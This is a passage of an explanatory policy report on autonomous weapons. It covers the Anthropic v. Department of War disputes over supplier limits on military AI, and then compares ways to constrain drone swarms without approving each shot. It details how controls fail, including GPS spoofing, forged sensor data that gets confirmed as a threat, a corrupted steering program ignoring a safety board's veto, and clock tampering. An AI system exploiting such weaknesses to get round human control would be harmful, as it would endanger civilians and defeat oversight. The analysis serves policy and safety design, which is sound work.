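Neither case is over. The government's appeal in the San Francisco case was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear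 it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier can or should be a check

Anthropic's restriction was a weak check on weapons already in use. Lin found that it existed only in the contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms. It also could not enforce the limits through software or shut down a model it had delivered.

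Anthropic's real power was to refuse the next sale, which is effective only if the customer can't buy elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised its concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The refusal delayed the Pentagon and started a public argument, but the Pentagon could still turn to other suppliers. The refusal would have had even less effect on drones like those Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia, which need no language model to recognise targets.

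The restriction also covered only full autonomy. Human Rights & Technology Justice Organizations (2026), a group of campaigners who filed a brief in the San Francisco case, argue that the Pentagon has already used Anthropic's technology in unlawful attacks without full autonomy. Lin did not have to decide whether that was true, but if it was, Anthropic's limits would not have prevented those attacks.

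The best argument that a supplier *should* act as a check is that, after testing its model, it may know better than the customer where the model fails. An engineer who won't certify a part for a use it can't survive is doing the job properly. Once there are fewer soldiers, engineers may also be among the few people left who can refuse. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. They can object to a kind of use, but unlike a soldier, they never see the particular attack.

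The argument against letting a company refuse is that nobody elected it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of technology that operations depend on. This objection is strongest against a company that could switch off weapons during a battle, because a few executives would then have the kind of private control over armed force that Davidson and colleagues fear. It is much weaker against a company that states its limits before the sale and lets the customer go elsewhere, which is what Anthropic offered to do.

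The government has since increased the penalties for refusal. In June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must now accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If other suppliers draw that conclusion, they may tell the Pentagon less about what their models can't do, which would make its weapons less safe even by its own standards.

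Both sides based their arguments on the unpredictability of these models. Anthropic saw it as a reason to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. At the May hearing in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. The judges treated this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but the same concern applies equally to a competitor's model with no restrictions.

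The courts have not decided who should set the limits. In March, Judge Lin called this a "public policy question" that was not for the court to answer in that case, California Insider reports. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and would still apply if Anthropic changed its position.

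## Limits that can replace approval of each shot

Autonomous weapons can be restricted even if no person approves each shot. A commander can decide in advance where, when, what and how often the weapons may attack. Engineers can add devices that stop the weapons. A military can test the weapons before using them and investigate their mistakes afterwards. These measures guard against different failures, and some stop working under jamming.

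### Limits on area, time, target type and number

An area limit is a boundary stored in the drone, which compares its position with the boundary and doesn't attack outside it. This works without a radio link as long as the drone calculates its position correctly. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, the drone may calculate that it is inside the boundary when it is outside, and attack a village there. A second method of navigation, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, makes this less likely.

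A time limit needs only a clock, so jamming doesn't affect it. It does nothing about mistakes that happen before the time runs out.

A limit on target type also works under jamming, but it depends on the recognition software, which may be the part that fails. Allowing only armoured vehicles is safer than allowing all vehicles, because fewer civilian objects look like a tank.

A limit on the number of attacks can be hard to enforce because the group has to keep a common count. If a commander allows a group of 30 drones ten attacks and jamming cuts the links between them, each drone may count no earlier attacks and carry out its own. The commander can prevent this by arming only ten of the drones before launch. The limit still doesn't ensure that the ten attacks hit the right targets.

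### A worked example for an air base

An air base might have 30 interceptor drones, each of which can fly only once. Attack drones may arrive too quickly for the crew to approve every launch, so the commander sets four limits instead.

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Area | Within 3 km of the base |
| Time | 20 minutes after activation |
| Target type | Uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 2 to 4 metres, flying towards the base |
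| Number | Ten launches, after which a person must release more |

Suppose a faulty software update makes every aircraft seem a third of its true size, so small aeroplanes with people aboard pass as drones. Interceptors launch at five a minute, and 60% are launched at the wrong aircraft. Without limits, all 30 interceptors would be gone after six minutes, 18 of them launched by mistake. With the limits, launches stop after two minutes, when ten interceptors have been used. On average six of those launches are mistakes, and at worst all ten are. The cap stops the attacks even if nobody has noticed the fault, and it gives the crew a reason to check what the first ten interceptors hit before releasing more.

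The other three limits help much less. The limit on target type failed. The time limit makes no difference, because the interceptors would run out long before the 20 minutes were up. The area limit protects aircraft more than 3 km away, but only if each interceptor checks its own position instead of relying on the faulty software's estimate of the target's distance. The cap still works because the launcher only has to count launches. A commander should include at least one limit that doesn't depend on the same software as the others.

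If the attack is real, the cap lets more drones through. Against 25 attack drones, ten interceptors with a 0.7 chance of success destroy seven on average, while one interceptor for each drone would destroy 17 or 18. The crew at the base can avoid most of this shortfall because the launchers are close enough to receive the order to release more interceptors by cable. A swarm 20 km away usually has no cable, so nobody could raise its cap during jamming.

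The limits can also fail when all the software works. At 10:00 the crew checks that no civilians are nearby and activates the swarm. At 10:12 families fleeing a village drive along a road 1 km from the base. An interceptor hits an attack drone above them, and the wreck, with its warhead, falls on their cars. The swarm stayed within every limit, because the target was a real attack drone, inside the area, within the time and under the cap. It would also have done so if it had attacked a hospital's delivery drone with a 3-metre wingspan.

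The commander could forbid interceptions above the road, but an enemy who noticed the gap would send drones along it. Hitting a drone above a road is also sometimes right, because it would kill more people if it reached the base, and none of the four limits provides a way to make that comparison.

A shorter time limit helps more. A car at 60 km an hour covers 20 km in 20 minutes, so to be sure that no car will enter the area in that time, the crew would have to know about traffic up to 23 km from the base. With a two-minute limit, they would only have to know about traffic up to 5 km away. But they would then have to give permission ten times in 20 minutes, and the tenth check could be as hurried as the approval of a single shot.

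### Approval of one threat at a time

A person can also approve a response to one particular threat for a short time. The software can then choose which drone responds, but the approval doesn't cover the next object that appears.

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested such limits in a simulation of two flying drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast. The three machines start a mission only if radar and a radio detector have both picked up an intruder, a camera has confirmed it, and a supervisor has authorised a response to that intruder. The authorisation expires after 15 seconds. A threat stops counting as confirmed after 10 seconds unless the camera confirms it again.

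The researchers ran three scenarios, 20 times each, in which the group should do nothing: the sensors gave conflicting readings, the camera's confirmation came too late, or the supervisor refused. The group started no mission in any of the 60 runs. With so few runs, however, the true failure rate in any one scenario could still be as high as 16%.

The expiry times also set a deadline for the supervisor. The group acted in every run when the authorisation came five or ten seconds after the first confirmation, but never when it came after 20 seconds, because by then the camera had lost sight of the intruder and the threat had expired. Even the quick 20-second review in the earlier examples would therefore have been too slow. Longer expiry times would give the supervisor more time to think, but the group would act on older information.

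If jamming blocks a new authorisation, the group does nothing. An authorisation that has already arrived stays valid until it expires, so a short loss of contact does not undo the human decision.

False evidence is a more serious problem. When the researchers fed the software forged radar, radio and camera data about a nonexistent intruder, it confirmed the threat every time, and only the supervisor's refusal could prevent a mission. The supervisor in these tests was a script with a fixed answer. A person who saw only the forged data might well have approved the mission.

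Approving action against a single threat doesn't by itself limit the number of responses. In an early version of the software, one authorisation kept producing new missions against the same intruder until the authorisation ended. The software sent both drones after the intruder, and the drones collided with each other. The researchers fixed this by having the software assign each target only once.

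### Shutdown when the link fails

The architecture behind this simulation also includes an automatic shutdown. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a "guard tone", a radio signal that each vehicle must keep receiving. If the signal stops, a circuit makes the vehicle land or switches it off. Jamming the signal therefore stops the vehicles, even if an operator's order to stop can't get through.

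This solves the problem of the stop order that never arrives, but it gives the enemy an easy defence, because jamming the tone can bring down the swarm. An air base whose interceptors land under jamming is open to attack. Hills and buildings can also interrupt the signal. Designers can allow a grace period to prevent false alarms, but a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 250 metres in ten seconds, which may be enough to finish an attack.

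Shutdown can also cause harm. A drone that switches off above a town falls on it, and one that lands behind enemy lines gives the enemy its software. In a milder version, a drone that lost its link would lose only its permission to attack new targets, and would fly home. This is close to what Scharre calls a fail-safe weapon, which the enemy still has a strong reason to jam.

### A separate device that can block commands

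A limit in software may fail if the software is faulty or an enemy has taken control of it. Borghoff and colleagues' design therefore puts a separate safety board between each vehicle's computer and its motors. The board uses the vehicle's own sensors and blocks a command if the vehicle is too close to an obstacle, tilts too far or has too little battery power. The simulation added a check on altitude. These checks need no radio link, so they still work when jamming cuts off the operator.

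In one simulated attack, a forged order sent a drone towards a building. The coordination software accepted the order, but the safety board stopped the drone about 6 metres from the building in every run. In another, the attacker had corrupted the program that steers the drone. The board at first relied on that program to carry out its veto, but the program ignored it and the drone hit the building in all ten runs. The drone stopped in time in all ten runs when a separate gate enforced the veto. A stop button that works through the weapon's own control software may therefore be useless if that software has been corrupted.

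The board was itself vulnerable because it used a clock to check whether its sensor data was recent. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the board treated data from working sensors as out of date and kept the drone on the ground. When they froze the clock at a plausible time, the board kept accepting old readings after the sensors had stopped. The researchers suggest giving the board an independent timer that an attacker can't change.

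These tests were entirely simulated. The planned board consists of analogue circuits, but the simulated one was a program on the same computer as the software it was meant to restrain. The tests therefore show that the logic works, but they do not show that the board would survive an attack on the whole computer. The simulation also left out the guard tone and the emergency stop.

Even a perfect board of this kind would not prevent most of the mistakes that matter in an attack. It can keep a drone from hitting a wall but can't tell a military truck from a farm truck. On a one-way attack drone, designers would have to remove the obstacle check because the drone is meant to hit its target.

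A more useful guard might control the fuse, so that the warhead can't explode outside a permitted area or after a set time. With its own clock and its own way to find its position, the guard could enforce the commander's limits even if the targeting software failed. It would not have protected the families on the road, because the attack above them was within those limits.

### Testing against opponents who adapt

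Directive 3000.09 requires tests of how autonomous weapons perform against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods after seeing how a weapon behaves. One team plays the enemy and tries jamming, decoys and false signals. Engineers fix the weaknesses it finds, and the team tries again. A weapon that passes should cope with the kinds of jamming the team thought of, but a real enemy may use others.

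More testing helps, but each extra week finds fewer weaknesses on average. Suppose a swarm's software has 20 weaknesses, and the test team has a 20% chance of finding each one in a given week. After ten weeks, about two weaknesses remain on average, and an enemy needs to find only one. Ten more weeks of testing would reduce the average to about 0.2, but soldiers who need the weapon would have to wait that much longer for it. A major software update could add new weaknesses, so the directive requires new tests after significant changes.

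### Records and incident reports

Records of an attack can help prevent another of the same kind, though they can't stop the attack itself. For each attack, the software would store the sensor data and the reason it chose the target. A reusable drone can return with these records, but a one-way drone destroys them when it explodes unless it has already transmitted them. Jamming may prevent transmission, so a military could have the fewest records from the places where its drones are most likely to make mistakes. A short message with the target's label, its position and one small picture is more likely to get through than video.

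Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses usually happen more often than accidents. If a fault causes a wrong attack once in 1,000 missions and a near miss once in 100, a military that collects both kinds of report should learn of the fault about ten times sooner. The friend-or-foe problem on the *Gettysburg* affected the Navy's whole surface fleet, and a shared file of incidents might have revealed how widespread it was before the ship fired on friendly jets.

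Somebody still has to report the incidents and read the reports. Units that expect punishment will report less, and a wrong attack may go unrecorded if nobody examines what the weapon hit.

### The Pentagon's review and the order to revise it

Many autonomous weapons need two senior approvals under Directive 3000.09, in addition to the usual legal review and testing. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

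Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against fast or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The interceptors at the air base would be exempt if an operator supervised them. For weapons that do need the review, the officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, but the commander still decides the area, duration and cap for a particular mission.

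On 5 June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a new review of it every year. It also replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

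The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the revision. The 2023 text is therefore the latest published version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new guidance may never become public.

NSPM-11 could make the rules looser or stricter. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure the AI they adopt is controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". An attack drone without a radio receiver would not qualify if the revised directive applied that definition strictly to each weapon in flight, but it might if corrective action could mean fixing the software before the next mission.

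Just Security recommends that the revision cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack, because future autonomy may lie in the network rather than in any one weapon. A review of a drone alone could miss a fault in the program that assigns its targets.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may put some of these rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text on autonomous weapons for the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets US defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements:

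- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end its operation, and they must receive enough data to monitor it.
- The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.
- A central repository must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

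The text would also make the directive's existing review process law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also have to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

These provisions would not bring back human approval of each shot, because the directive already lets a weapon choose its own targets after activation. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment codifies the directive, but O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, overstate its effect when they write that it would stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain. The more concrete requirement, that operators can intervene, would probably rule out a drone with no antenna, like the Molniya that Russia used in Zaporizhzhia. A drone with a receiver could still attack while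 jamming prevented anyone from reaching it.

The bill was not yet law in early December. The committee formally reported its version on 16 June, and the House passed a defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. The House released a version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The June provisions are therefore a committee's proposal, which negotiators can still change or drop.

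The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. The air base's interceptors are weapons of this kind.

### Too loose or too slow

Critics who think the rules are too loose can cite the waiver, the exemptions and the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate text lists what a weapon must allow an operator to do, but not how much the operator must know or how many attacks one decision may cover. It also leaves out a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for robust limits in the defence bill.

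Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill people and therefore easier to go to war. Better fail-safes would not answer this objection, because a weapon that never hits the wrong target would make going to war even easier.

Enforcement may be a bigger weakness than the wording. The Senate text requires the Pentagon's operational test office to check weapons against adaptive adversaries. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted the cut, the office would have to test more weapons with far fewer people.

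The opposite complaint is that reviews keep useful weapons from soldiers who are already under attack. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force refuses to put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat from drones moves fast. In a memo of 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record every delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months and has to take account of what adversaries are doing.

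Hegseth is right that people on a base without interceptors can die while officials review the paperwork. But the memo concerns approval to buy and field counter-drone weapons in general, so it isn't evidence that the senior review of autonomous weapons causes the delay. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from that review.

Recording only the risks of delay would also bias officials toward approving weapons. An official who blocked a weapon would have a risk on file, while one who approved a weapon that later shot down a friendly aircraft might not. The Senate's incident repository would record such incidents, so the Pentagon could compare the harm from waiting with the harm from fielding weapons too early.

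The limits also differ in how much delay they cause. A senior review or a long series of tests can delay a weapon by months, while a commander can set an area, a time limit and a cap in minutes. A military in a hurry could field a new interceptor early with a small area and a low cap, then relax both as test results and incident reports came in.
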